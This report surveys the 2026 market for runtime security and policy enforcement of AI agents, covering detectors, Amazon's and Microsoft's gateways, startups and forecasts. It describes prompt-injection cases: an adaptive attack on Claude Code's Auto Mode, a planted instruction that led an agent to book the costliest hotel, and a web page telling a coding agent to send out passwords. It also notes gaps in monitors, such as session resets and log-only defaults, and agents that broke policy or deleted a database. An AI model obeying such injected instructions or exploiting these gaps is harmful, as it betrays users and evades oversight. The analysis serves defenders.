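False-alarm rates vary widely among model-based products. *WARD* (2026) compares guards for agents that use websites. Two versions of an earlier guard had false-alarm rates of 7.2% and 13.1%, and reduced the agents' performance by 5.9% and 7.9%. WARD's rate was about 0.25%, with almost no loss of performance, but its developers ran the comparison and had an interest in the result.

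*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) is more independent. It re-tests openly available prompt-injection detectors and finds that changing only a text's format can change the false-alarm rate. A detector that rarely misjudges ordinary prose may therefore flag a harmless web page or database record. Four detectors kept false alarms near zero on both agent benchmarks and caught more than half of the injections, but only two of them caught more than 70%. The researchers advise companies to measure false alarms on their own agents' tool outputs and calculate how many tasks those false alarms would block. The study doesn't cover closed commercial detectors.

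### Vendors' accuracy figures

F5 reports that its AI Guardrails product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 hostile inputs (98.36%) in a test by SecureIQLab, an outside laboratory. The inputs covered ten categories of threat, including toxic output and biased content, so the score partly measures how well the product filters language rather than how well it controls an agent's actions. The score also counts only hostile inputs, so a product that blocked every input, including legitimate ones, would score 100%.

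In the press release *The world's best cybersecurity vendors blocked 31% of attacks*, VectorCertain reports that its product blocked every attack in the company's own evaluation, had no false alarms and always decided in under 100 milliseconds. The company counts 14,208 tests, but these cover only 38 attack techniques in three scenarios. Because VectorCertain selected the cases and ran the tests itself, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the product would handle other attacks.

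Some common tests are starting to appear. The open *AgentShield Benchmark* has 537 cases and scores products on detection, false alarms and delay. Its penalty for false alarms is 40 × *f*^1.3 points, where *f* is the share of legitimate requests that a product blocks. A product that blocks half of them loses about 16 points, while one that blocks a tenth loses only about 2. Most companies would find an agent close to unusable if it refused one legitimate request in ten, so a buyer should check the false-alarm rate separately from the overall score.

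In June, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, published a proposed draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), which covers gateways, controls inside agents and features of agent platforms. In late November, Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* still marked products from Cisco and CrowdStrike "Lab: pending". For now, a buyer who wants to compare detection, false alarms and delay across commercial products will probably have to run its own tests.

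### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks can also give a false impression of safety, even when an outside company runs the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code with Auto Mode that Anthropic commissioned. An outside firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this system, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

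Both results can be correct. The first shows that the system handled those 72 scenarios reliably, but repeating a scenario ten times reveals little about how the system would handle a different one. Real attackers can study a product and keep trying until something works. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* treats its own detection rates as upper limits.

Coded rules are less exposed to this problem, but an attacker can still look for harmful actions they permit. FORGE's tests used one standard set of attacks, so the results don't show how well its policies would stop an attacker who had read them.

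### Harm the rules allow, and rules that are wrong

One of FORGE's failures shows how a permitted action can do harm. A user asked for a hotel in Paris on certain dates, below a maximum price. A planted instruction told the agent to book the most expensive hotel for the same dates. The data-origin policy allowed the booking because the hotel was in a trusted catalogue and the user had asked for a booking. Nobody had written a rule to check the price. This happened in three runs, all without AgentDojo's built-in defence.

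Such gaps may be common. *Think Before You Act* reports that 42 of 101 incorrect calls from its development runs failed none of the prepared policy questions. The questions covered the company's rules, not the customer's request, so they could miss an agent that changed the wrong passenger's flight while following every rule.

Benchmarks can also miss harm. tau2-bench mainly checks the final state of the database, so it can give full marks to an agent that broke a rule along the way. FORGE reports 17 retail trials, run without the monitor, in which the agent looked up product information before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids. The benchmark gave 13 of them full marks.

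A company that has no correct final database to compare against might instead ask a language model to review its agents' conversations. Im tested this on 11 conversations in which human reviewers had confirmed a forbidden change. A GPT-4.1 mini reviewer approved all 11, even when given the policy. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught all 11 when given the policy, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that the humans considered entirely correct. A company relying on either reviewer would misjudge how well its enforcement was working.

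Finally, a monitor enforces the rules it is given, even when they are wrong. FORGE's developers had a language model translate the airline's written policy into formal rules five times, and tested each translation on three tasks, five times each. With their own handwritten policy, all 15 runs succeeded. Two of the translations matched that result, but the worst succeeded in only 10 runs. In seven of the eight failures across the five translations, the monitor blocked a legitimate cancellation. Under the original policy, a customer's reason for cancelling matters only if the right to cancel depends on travel insurance. Some translations wrongly required an acceptable reason for every cancellation, or required the customer's latest message to confirm it.

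All five translations had passed the developers' checks, which compared each translation's verdicts with a language model's on the same recorded conversations. In the recordings used to check the faulty cancellation rule, the agent had proposed three cancellations, all of them forbidden. A rule that blocked every cancellation would also have passed, so a company testing a policy needs examples of requests the policy should allow as well as requests it should block.

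## What do the large platforms already include?

Amazon and Microsoft both sell checks that can block an agent's tool call before it runs. Amazon's checks apply the customer's rules to every call that passes through its gateway. Microsoft's cover more kinds of agent, but by default they record suspicious calls and let them through. Several parts of Microsoft's product were still in preview (open to customers before official release) in the second half of 2026. Microsoft can also list agents that run on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but listing an agent doesn't enable Microsoft to block its actions.

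### Amazon's gateway

AgentCore, Amazon's service for building and running agents, includes an enforcement feature called Policy. AWS released it in preview on 2 December 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). The full release followed on 3 March 2026, in 13 of AWS's data-centre regions.

To turn on the check, a developer has to create a policy engine, add rules to it and attach it to a gateway. The gateway then blocks any call that no rule permits. If the shop's engine held only its refund rule, the support agent could issue refunds but couldn't look up an order through the same gateway until someone added a rule for that too.

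The check runs outside the agent's code, so a security team can lower the refund limit without asking developers to change the agent. AWS promises the same enforcement regardless of how a customer built the agent. In principle, the gateway can even check an agent that runs on another company's servers, as long as the agent calls its tools through the gateway.

AWS charges by usage, with no upfront cost, so a company can try the check on one agent without buying a licence for its whole staff.

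In June AWS connected Policy to Guardrails, its existing set of content filters. The filters check each tool's inputs and outputs for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information (Ishikawa, 2026, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*). A filter returns a score, which a rule can use like any other fact. For example, the shop could forbid its agent to send an email that scores high for sensitive information. The score is an estimate, so the filter can still miss such an email. At launch the filters worked in only five regions, so a customer whose gateway ran in Frankfurt could use the rules but not the filters.

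### The limits of Amazon's history-aware rules

The shop could enforce its $500 session limit with Dogwood, AWS's language for rules about earlier actions. AWS says a policy engine can hold at most 25 of these rules, each with up to three conditions about the past, and no condition can look back more than 24 hours. AWS also requires the gateway and all its tools to be in the same account and region. Many large companies spread their systems over dozens of accounts. If the shop's customer database were in one account and its mail server in another, these rules couldn't stop an agent from emailing outsiders after reading the full customer list.

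When an administrator adds or edits a history-aware rule, AWS ends every open session. The agent has to start a new session with an empty history, which resets the count. Suppose an agent has refunded $398 when the shop lowers its limit from $500 to $400. The agent's next request fails, it opens a new session, and it can then refund another $398.

AWS links an agent's actions through a token sent with each request. Its own components forward the token automatically. Customers can also route requests through an outside vendor's gateway, but they have to write code that forwards the token, or the history-aware rules stop working.

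Customers who use these rules also lose automated analysis, one of Cedar's main benefits. According to InfoQ, AWS can't run that analysis on a set of rules that includes conditions about the past, which is why it made Dogwood a separate language. Decisions may also take longer as a session's record grows. The shop therefore has to choose between a refund policy that AWS can analyse completely and one that stops the third refund. The second is probably more useful to the shop, but the shop would need to test it with sample sessions.

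AWS is extending the mathematical approach with Greenlight, a service it opened in preview on 1 December 2026. A company sets limits for its agents, turns them into rules, and gets a proof that the agents will stay within them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the service as a replacement for testing agents one scenario at a time, which takes too long when they handle thousands of tasks a day. AWS also hopes companies will need fewer human approvals. A proof would be better than a few hundred test cases, but like Cedar's analysis it can't catch a limit that somebody typed wrongly.

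### Microsoft's Agent 365

Microsoft's Agent 365 is mainly a management product. It keeps a register of a company's agents, with their owners, permissions and activity, and connects it to Microsoft's existing security tools. It went on general sale on 1 May 2026, and Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it. The runtime checks come from Defender, Microsoft's security product, and were released on a different schedule.

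| Capability | On 1 May 2026 | Later in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Managing agents that act for a user, or in the background with their own credentials | Released | |
| Limiting which websites Copilot Studio agents and agents on laptops can contact | Released | |
| Blocking calls to tools registered with Agent 365 | Preview | Still labelled a preview in June |
| Listing agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds | Preview | Still a preview in June |
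| Finding agents on employees' computers | Preview | Released on 29 October |
| Blocking coding agents on employees' computers | Planned | Preview in June |

A company that bought Agent 365 the day it went on sale got a register, identity controls and network restrictions as finished features. Runtime blocking of tool calls was available only in preview, and Microsoft warns that preview features aren't meant for production use.

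The word "block" also has several meanings in Microsoft's documentation. An administrator who blocks an agent in the Microsoft 365 admin centre stops people from using it at all. That would end the run of 40 refunds, along with every legitimate refund. But Microsoft notes that blocking an agent built with SharePoint or Foundry, its platform for developers, only removes the agent from Copilot Chat, so people could presumably keep using it through other applications. Administrators can also permit or block a capability, such as sending email, across a whole organisation (Microsoft, 2025). This is static access control, because it doesn't depend on who the email is for or what the agent has read.

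Microsoft enforces policies at runtime through what it calls the tooling gateway. The gateway handles calls to Microsoft's own tools, which give agents access to a company's Microsoft 365 data, and to any MCP servers the customer has registered with Agent 365. Defender evaluates each call and each tool response, and can stop a risky action before it completes. *Runtime Protection for Agents*, Trent's newsletter article about these controls, lists attempts to evade safeguards and secrets leaking through tool calls among the threats Defender covers. A third refund of $199 shows neither of these signs of an attack, so a shop that wants a spending limit would still need to set that rule elsewhere.

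Defender blocks nothing at this gateway until an administrator writes a custom rule. According to Trent, the default rule records a matching action but lets it complete. A company that connects Defender and keeps the default settings therefore gets only monitoring. The default is sensible because users would quickly object to a new check that wrongly blocked 5% of calls. But some companies will probably never change it, and may believe they have enforcement.

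The protection also varies with the tool used to build the agent. Every agent that Agent 365 manages gets the basic checks, which can block actions. Copilot Studio agents get additional checks before their tools run, but an administrator has to set these up. These checks use the same callout that outside vendors use. Microsoft says that the only additional protection for Foundry agents is alerts. It calls these alerts "near-real-time", which means they arrive shortly after the event, when the money may already be gone.

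### Can Microsoft stop an agent on Amazon's cloud?

Microsoft advertises Agent 365 as a single place to manage agents "regardless of how or where they work". An administrator can connect an Amazon, Google, Salesforce or Databricks account, and the agents there appear in Microsoft's register without any changes to their code.

Administrators can take only limited action on a listed agent. When Microsoft introduced the preview, it said the first action available was deletion, and in May it promised controls to start and stop agents "soon". According to the setup instructions, Microsoft asks for permission to list agents, read their details and delete them on Google's platform, and for the same permissions plus the right to run agents on Amazon's. None of these permissions would let Microsoft intercept an agent's calls to its tools, so it couldn't block the third refund and let the first two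 stand.

In November Microsoft added two more controls, both in preview. The first gives agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies an identity in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, with the last of these connections due in December. An administrator can revoke that identity, which should cut off the agent's access to systems that rely on Entra. It wouldn't stop the refunds if the shop's payment system accepts a separate key that the agent already holds. The second control lets Defender assess agents on Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms for risky settings and recommend fixes, according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026). An assessment might show that the refund agent has more access than it needs, but it doesn't check any refunds.

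Microsoft has one way to block a single action by an agent on another cloud. Developers can use Microsoft's developer tools to bring an agent under Agent 365's management, whether it is hosted on AWS, Google Cloud or anywhere else. If the shop registered its refund tool with Agent 365 and its Amazon-hosted agent called the tool through Microsoft's gateway, Defender could apparently check the call. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* includes third-party agents among those the product supports, which is accurate for agents connected this way but would be misleading for agents that Microsoft has merely found and listed.

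Microsoft and Amazon can each enforce rules on an agent that runs elsewhere, but only if the customer sends the agent's calls through that company's gateway. Microsoft appears to be adding to its gateways. InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists a standalone Azure AI Gateway among the November announcements.

### Coding agents on employees' computers

Many coding agents run on laptops, so their commands may never pass through a cloud gateway. Microsoft covers some of these agents with Defender for Endpoint, its security software for employees' computers. In June it supported two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and the command-line version of Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Defender uses the hooks that both agents provide.

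Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that fetches a project's documentation from the web. The page contains hidden instructions to read a local file of passwords and post the contents to an outside address. Defender scans the page when the tool returns it, detects the instructions, and blocks the action before any data leaves the laptop. Administrators can choose to block, only record, or turn the scans off, and Microsoft recommends starting with recording. A separate protection prevents unauthorised changes to this setting, which partly addresses the problem that developers can often delete ordinary hooks.

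The scans check for prompt injection, but many accidents don't involve it. For example, Defender would probably have let Grigorev's agent delete his database, because nobody had planted an instruction.

Microsoft Defender discovers many more coding agents than it can block. It discovers OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini command-line agent, for example, but neither was on Microsoft's June list for runtime protection. Miller (2026), in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, calls the range of agents it protects "narrow but important". The product requires a Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 licence. Microsoft announced in October that discovery had moved out of preview (*Now generally available*, 2026), and said in November that it was extending the runtime protection on Windows.

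When Defender checks Claude Code, Microsoft is an outside vendor. It depends on Anthropic to keep supporting the hooks and to send the information Defender needs, just as CrowdStrike depends on Microsoft in Copilot Studio.

Companies that make coding agents mostly provide a way to run checks and leave the customer to write them. Anthropic's hooks and callout work this way. Auto Mode goes further by including its own instructions for judging commands. All of these work only in Anthropic's products. Codex also supports hooks. A company whose developers use three coding agents would have to write its rules in three places or buy a product that does so for them.

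### Prices and bundles

Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month. A company needs a licence for each person who manages or sponsors agents, or who uses agents to work on their behalf, according to Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*. An agent that books meeting rooms for 2,000 employees would require licences worth $30,000 a month even if most people used it once a week, though the same licences would cover every other agent those people use. AWS charges by usage, so enforcing policy on the same agent would cost little there, while an agent that made millions of tool calls for a team of five would cost more.

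Few large customers will consider the $15 price by itself, because Microsoft also includes Agent 365 in Microsoft 365 E7. That bundle costs $99 per user per month and includes Microsoft's office software, the Copilot assistant and its most advanced security tools. VentureBeat gives the separate prices as $57 for E5, the previous top bundle, rising to $60 in July, and $30 for Copilot. From July, a company already paying for both could move from $90 per user to E7 for $9 more, and get Agent 365 along with extra identity and security products. For 2,000 users, the move would add $18,000 a month, compared with $30,000 for buying Agent 365 alone.

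The bundle is a deliberate strategy. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, wrote that customers "do not want multiple tools stitched together". He has an interest in saying so, but security chiefs who have to justify each new supplier may well agree.

Microsoft has also made an existing control, Conditional Access, depend on the new licence when it is applied to agents. Conditional Access decides whether to let a user into a system based on signals such as their location and how risky their account looks, and Microsoft has extended it to agents. In August, Microsoft changed its documentation to state that applying Conditional Access to agents requires an Agent 365 licence, according to Entra Diff's *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026). The previous version said the requirement would start soon.

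Microsoft charges little for some of its monitoring. Defender for AI Services, which detects threats to AI applications, has a list price of $0.0008 per 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and Microsoft charges nothing for Foundry agents. A company with 10,000 conversations a day of 10,000 tokens each would pay $80 a day. A vendor that sold only alerts would find this price hard to undercut.

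### Free software

A company can also get enforcement software for free. AWS publishes Cedar and Dogwood as open source, so anyone can use them outside Amazon's cloud, and competitors can build products on them. Microsoft offers the Agent Governance Toolkit, and NVIDIA offers OpenShell.

Dogwood provides a language for writing rules and a program that evaluates them. According to InfoQ, the program is a reference version that isn't ready for production use. To enforce its $500 limit with Dogwood on its own servers, the shop would need a gateway or hook that intercepts every refund, a reliable, correctly ordered record of completed refunds stored where the agent can't reach it, and a way to tell which session each request belongs to. It would also need a way to reach a manager when a refund needs approval, logs for its auditors, and someone on call to fix the system when it fails.

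AWS's paid service supplies the gateway, the event record and the logs. A good engineering team could build the rest for one agent in perhaps a few weeks, but maintaining it for hundreds of agents is ongoing work. Free software therefore competes mainly with vendors that sell little more than a rule engine.

The table compares what the main offerings cover within each company's own products and beyond them.

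| Offering | The company's own products | Other companies' products | Before anyone changes the settings | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's Policy in AgentCore | Can block calls through AgentCore's gateway | Can block calls from agents hosted elsewhere that use the gateway | No check until a developer attaches a policy engine, which then blocks whatever no rule permits | By usage |
| Microsoft's Defender with Agent 365 | Can block calls to registered tools and, once connected, Copilot Studio tool calls; extra alerts for Foundry agents | Can block calls to registered tools; otherwise lists agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds, assesses their settings and can delete them | Records calls to registered tools and allows them | $15 per user per month, or within the $99 bundle |
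| Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint | Can block GitHub Copilot's command-line agent | Can block Claude Code; finds Codex and Gemini's command-line agent | No check until an administrator enables it | Needs a Plan 2 licence |
| Anthropic's hooks and callout | Can block tool calls in Claude Code; the callout also covers the Claude apps | None | No check until the customer supplies one | Callout for enterprise customers only |
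| Cedar and Dogwood | Already part of AgentCore | Any agent, if the customer builds the interception and records | No check until the customer builds one | Free |

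## Who are the independent vendors, and what has become of them?

In 2026, investors put about $453 million into nine startups that sell security for AI agents, and larger companies have bought more than a dozen such startups since the start of 2025. Most of the buyers are security companies that don't run the platforms their products police, so many of the products are still independent of those platforms even though the startups that made them are no longer separate companies. Sales are much less well documented. Only one of the deals came with a revenue figure in dollars, and that figure was small compared with the price.

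### What the startups sell

MintMCP sells a gateway that intercepts MCP tool calls. It also sells a separate layer for commands and file reads on an employee's computer, which never reach a gateway. According to Hayes (2026), in *This Week in Agent Infrastructure*, an article on the AI-written news site Forkast, the gateway offers three kinds of check: ready-made detectors for prompt injection and personal data, matching against patterns that the customer declares, and short JavaScript programs for more complicated rules. The shop could probably express its $200 cap on a single refund as a pattern, but its $500 session limit would need a program.

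Gateways are a hard product for a startup to defend. Hayes lists ServiceNow and Citrix among the larger companies that have added gateways to software their customers already use. Gartner expects major vendors to keep their lead in AI gateways for this reason, and sees more startups entering two other segments, AI application security and AI usage control.

Zenity works mainly inside other companies' agent platforms, through connections such as Copilot Studio's callout. Its software checks every action against the customer's rules and responds to a breach by blocking the action or shutting down the agent, depending on severity (Deutscher, 2026, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*). Administrators describe forbidden behaviour in plain English and an AI assistant turns the descriptions into rules, so the translation errors that researchers found in other systems could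 occur here too.

Zenity (2026) says it "deterministically allows, modifies or blocks" an action before it occurs, and lists agents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon among those it covers. Copilot Studio's callout doesn't let a vendor modify an action, so Zenity can't do all three there.

A separate group of products covers coding agents. HiddenLayer (2026) is extending its runtime product to these agents under the name Agent Harness Security, which it says will flag and stop manipulation, tool misuse and unauthorised actions as they happen.

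AIR intervenes earlier, before an agent installs an add-on. Coding agents can find and install add-ons on their own, including MCP servers, plugins and skills (packaged instructions for a particular kind of task). *Partnering with Air*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the startup, describes a product that examines each add-on, runs it in isolation, and intercepts the installation if it is unsafe. If an add-on later proves malicious, AIR (2026) says a security team can trace every agent that depends on it and revoke it across the organisation. AIR also screens instructions and data on their way into an agent's context, according to SiliconANGLE's *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents* (2026).

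All of this controls what goes into an agent. It could keep out an add-on that tells the shop's agent to send refunds to a stranger. It would not have helped Grigorev, whose agent deleted his database with Terraform, an ordinary tool he had chosen himself. AIR also sells a product that monitors what agents do while running, but Sequoia describes it as detection and response.

Astrix and Entro belong to the agent-identity group, which Mogilevsky describes as managing agents' identities and access under "zero-trust" policies. Under these policies, a system checks each access request, even from an agent already on the company's network. An identity product can withdraw a forgotten key to the payment system or limit what an agent may do with it, but identity checks alone wouldn't stop the shop's 40 refunds. Apono and Keycard are closer to runtime enforcement because their products also consider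 the agent's stated purpose or its recent calls.

Some startups don't fit neatly into any of these groups. Rein Security installs a sidecar, a small program that runs next to the agent. According to *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026), the sidecar analyses users' prompts, requests to other software and database access, and compares them with a baseline of the agent's normal behaviour. This gives Rein a record of database queries that an MCP gateway might never receive. But the customer must be able to install the sidecar, which presumably rules out agents that run on Microsoft's servers.

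Pretxt's engine evaluates each action in milliseconds and intercepts those that break the company's rules. Wheatley (2026) reports in *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer* that the startup avoids language-model judges and says its engine is up to 60 times as fast. Wheatley calls the engine "near-deterministic", so a buyer who wants repeatable answers for an auditor should ask which part of it can vary.

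Straiker and NeuralTrust each sell runtime protection as part of a bundle. Straiker finds a company's agents, attacks them to expose weaknesses and protects them while they run, as Dina (2026) reports in *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*. NeuralTrust (2026) lists runtime protection, automated red teaming, evaluation and observability. JetStream focuses more on management. Fortune (2026) describes its governance product, which also tracks what each AI workflow costs and who is responsible for it.

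### Who raised money in 2026

The table lists funding rounds in date order. A seed round is usually a startup's first substantial funding, and the letters mark later rounds.

| Startup | Date | Amount | What it does about an agent's actions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetStream | March | $34 million, seed | Mainly governs and tracks | Fortune |
| NeuralTrust | 18 June | $20 million, seed | Runtime protection, plus testing and monitoring | Dina (2026), in *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents* |
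| Straiker | 30 June | $64 million, Series A | Runtime protection, plus discovery and testing | Dina |
| Zenity | 3 August | $125 million, Series C | Blocks actions where the platform allows it, and monitors | Zenity |
| AIR | 1 September | $50 million | Blocks unsafe add-ons and monitors actions | AIR |
| HiddenLayer | 2 September | $100 million, Series B | Runtime protection, plus scanning and attack simulation | HiddenLayer |
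| Rein Security | 8 October | $25 million, Series A | Analyses behaviour at runtime and aims to prevent harmful actions | Wheatley |
| Pretxt | 17 November | $5 million, seed | Intercepts actions that break rules | Wheatley |

These rounds total $423 million, or $453 million with Lasso Security's $30 million in September. Pretxt, the startup in the table whose product is closest to pure enforcement, raised the least. The larger sums went to companies that also find agents, test them or scan what they load. HiddenLayer, for example, has raised more than $155 million since 2022, according to SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, and its platform includes supply-chain security and simulated attacks. Outsiders can't tell how much of the money will pay for enforcement.

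Some of the investors are tied to companies that sell agents or agent security. Microsoft's venture fund, M12, has a stake in HiddenLayer, and the venture arm of the software company Workday has one in Straiker. JetStream's backers include George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike. A minority stake may give a possible future buyer or competitor an early view of the business, though it doesn't turn the startup's product into a platform offering.

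### Who bought whom

In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, CrowdStrike bought Pangea, and Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, bought Invariant Labs. That September, F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, which had raised just over $40 million, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Paladin led the Series A and follow-on financings for CalypsoAI*.

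The purchases continued in 2026. In June, Palmer (2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*) described the acquisition of AI specialists as a defining theme of much of the year. A week later SailPoint, which sells identity management, bought Entro for a reported $200 million (Deutscher 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*). Fortinet bought Virtue AI in August (Kerravala 2026, *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*). Cisco bought Astrix, Check Point bought Cyata, and F5 added SurePath AI, according to Security World Market. CrowdStrike has moved to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode for observability and testing.

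Some of the buyers are also merging with one another. In November CrowdStrike agreed to pay $43.9 billion for Zscaler, whose products work with Anthropic's callout. A company that uses CrowdStrike to check its Copilot Studio agents and Zscaler to check Claude may soon have a single supplier for both.

For most customers, these sales haven't reduced the choice of independent products as much as you might expect from the number of deals. Check Point still sells Lakera's filter, now called AI Guardrails, and has no agent platform to favour. In June, F5 launched a combined AI Security Platform, which it says runs on customers' own premises and in public clouds. A security company has a good reason to keep a product working on every major platform, because its customers use several.

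Support can still lapse after a sale, particularly when the buyer merges the product into a larger one. Palo Alto Networks absorbed Protect AI into its Prisma AIRS product suite, and its *Deploy Bravely with Prisma AIRS* includes a standard legal warning to investors that the company may not get the expected benefits of its acquisitions. A customer renewing a contract after a sale should check that the new owner still supports each platform the customer's agents run on.

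OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is different because OpenAI supplies models and agents. Promptfoo mainly tests AI systems and doesn't block their actions, so the market lost an independent tester of OpenAI's agents. In August, Anaconda, which sells a platform for building AI software, bought Enkrypt AI to add security and governance to that platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). Enkrypt AI is therefore no longer an independent vendor for companies that build agents with Anaconda's tools, though it is still independent of Amazon and Microsoft.

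### Why Zenity sold

Zenity was one of the best-placed startups in this market. In April 2026 Gartner named it the company to beat in AI agent governance, and in August Zenity raised $125 million. On 3 December F5 announced that it would buy Zenity for about $700 million.

F5 justifies buying Zenity partly on the grounds that Zenity depends on other companies' platforms. F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, wrote that "Zenity alone can enforce to the extent of its integrations", as Otto (2026) reports in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*. F5's own products sit in the path of network traffic, so they can block a request without a platform's help, but they lack information about what an agent is meant to do.

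Anand gives the example of a calendar invitation containing a hidden instruction to an agent. Zenity would supply the context, F5 would block the instruction, and the agent could still read the invitation and keep working. F5 also plans to use its traffic data to improve Zenity's models for detecting malicious behaviour. The companies do not yet have a combined product that does any of this. They expect to complete the deal in the first quarter of 2027 if regulators approve.

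F5 says it will pay about $700 million for Zenity, but Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) gives the price as $900 million. EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026) reports that the deal includes extra shares meant to keep Zenity's employees. These shares may account for the difference.

### How much do customers pay?

The Zenity deal provides the best evidence of what one of these companies earns. Deutscher reports that F5 raised its revenue growth forecast for the year partly because it expects $20 million from Zenity. F5's financial year ends in September, so that sum covers six to nine months, depending on when the deal closes. Zenity's revenue under F5 would therefore be roughly $27 million to $40 million a year, and F5 is paying about 17 to 26 times that.

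This is real income, and Zenity's customers are mostly very large organisations, but it may not cover the company's costs. Zenity has more than 230 employees, and if each costs $200,000 a year (a guess, but not a high one for a security company with offices in New York and Tel Aviv), staff alone would cost $46 million. F5 expects its planned investment in combining the products to reduce its margins, and doesn't expect them to grow again until its 2029 financial year.

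Other startups publish growth rates without the amounts behind them. HiddenLayer reports that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, grew more than tenfold in a year. Noma Security reported growth of more than 1,300%, or more than fourteenfold, when it raised $100 million in 2025, according to My Startup World's *Noma Security secures $100 million in Series B funding*. But Noma had only come out of stealth in November 2024. A tenfold increase could mean growth from $300,000 to $3 million or from $5 million to $50 million, and only the larger company could pay several hundred employees.

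Zenity has grown fast, but its revenue is still modest. It says it tripled its revenue in each of the past two years and was on track to triple it again in 2026, which would be a 27-fold increase over three years. If revenue reached $40 million in 2026, the top of the range implied by F5's forecast, it was about $1.5 million in 2023.

The number of customers is more informative. HiddenLayer signed more than 50 new customers in a year, in banking, insurance, government and other fields, and Noma reported "dozens". These are probably large contracts with organisations that examine suppliers carefully. However, not all of the customers are at arm's length. The only one Zenity quotes in its August announcement is SoftBank Corp., and SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 invested in the same round.

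Renewals would be even better evidence, because a company may buy a product in a hurry after an incident and then find that it blocks too much. Neither Zenity nor HiddenLayer gives a renewal rate in its announcement. Zenity says its longest-standing customers include many Fortune 50 companies, which suggests that some have renewed. For most of the market, it is too early to know. If HiddenLayer's 50 new customers signed one-year contracts, most will first decide whether to renew in 2027.

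Failures are even harder to count, because a startup that runs out of money can sell its staff and code for a small, undisclosed sum, and the announcement will look much like one for a successful sale.

### Why investors can profit from a business that doesn't last

The price investors pay in a funding round reflects what they expect to sell their shares for later. They don't need the startup to make a profit or stay independent, as long as somebody buys it at a higher price.

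F5's price for Zenity is $200 million above the startup's last valuation, according to the Israeli news site CTech. That implies the last valuation was about $500 million. If Zenity was valued at that amount in August's round, an investor who joined then will gain about 40% within months, whether or not Zenity ever made a profit. CalypsoAI sold for about four and a half times the total it had raised.

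Venture funds can also do well when most of their startups fail. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten agent-security startups. Nine close and return nothing. A large security company buys the tenth, and the fund receives $250 million for its stake. The fund has made two and a half times its money, but a customer who picked one of the ten vendors at random would probably have had to replace its enforcement software.

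The $453 million is therefore good evidence that investors expect either large sales to customers or further acquisitions, though it doesn't show which. The deals of the past two years make acquisitions a reasonable bet. Gartner analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew in March that guardian agents would be very "disruptive" for existing security vendors, which have so far responded largely by buying startups that might have threatened their business.

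### Did Gartner halve its forecast?

Startups often cite Gartner's forecasts for guardian agents to support their plans, but those forecasts appear to have fallen sharply. In June 2025, Gartner predicted that guardian agents would account for "at least 10 to 15%" of agentic AI markets by 2030. In its February 2026 market guide, Gartner puts the figure at 6% or more, worth over $3 billion a year, according to the third-party summary *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*.

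The first forecast included tools that only review or monitor an AI system's work, while the second counts only products that also enforce rules at runtime. The lower percentage could therefore reflect a narrower definition, lower expectations or both.

The bases may also differ. In 2025, Gartner forecast a share of "agentic AI markets" without giving a dollar value. The 2026 figure rests on an estimate by another research firm, MarketsandMarkets, that the market for AI agents will reach $52.62 billion in 2030. Six per cent of that is $3.16 billion. If the 2025 forecast used the same base, it would come to between $5.3 billion and $7.9 billion.

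AgilePoint, a vendor that offers the guide to its potential customers, advertises a guardian-agent market of more than $3 billion by 2030, "growing at 46% CAGR" (compound annual growth rate). That rate appears to come from the MarketsandMarkets estimate for all AI agents, and it can't fit Gartner's other numbers. The MarketsandMarkets estimate of 46.3% annual growth to $52.62 billion in 2030 implies an agent market of about $11.5 billion in 2026. Gartner estimates that companies now spend under 1% of their agent budgets on guardian agents, which would be less than $115 million. That spending would have to grow by about 130% a year to reach $3.16 billion by 2030. At 46% a year, it would reach only about $525 million.

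Gartner puts the broader market for "securing AI" at $2.8 billion for 2026. One segment of it, AI gateways, comes fairly close to enforcement. Gartner expects spending on AI gateways to be $251 million in 2026 and $429 million in 2027, although they also carry traffic unrelated to agents' tool calls.

If the estimate of less than $115 million is about right, investors gave nine startups roughly four times as much in 2026 as all customers spent on guardian agents. The comparison is rough because these startups also earn money from testing and other products outside Gartner's definition.

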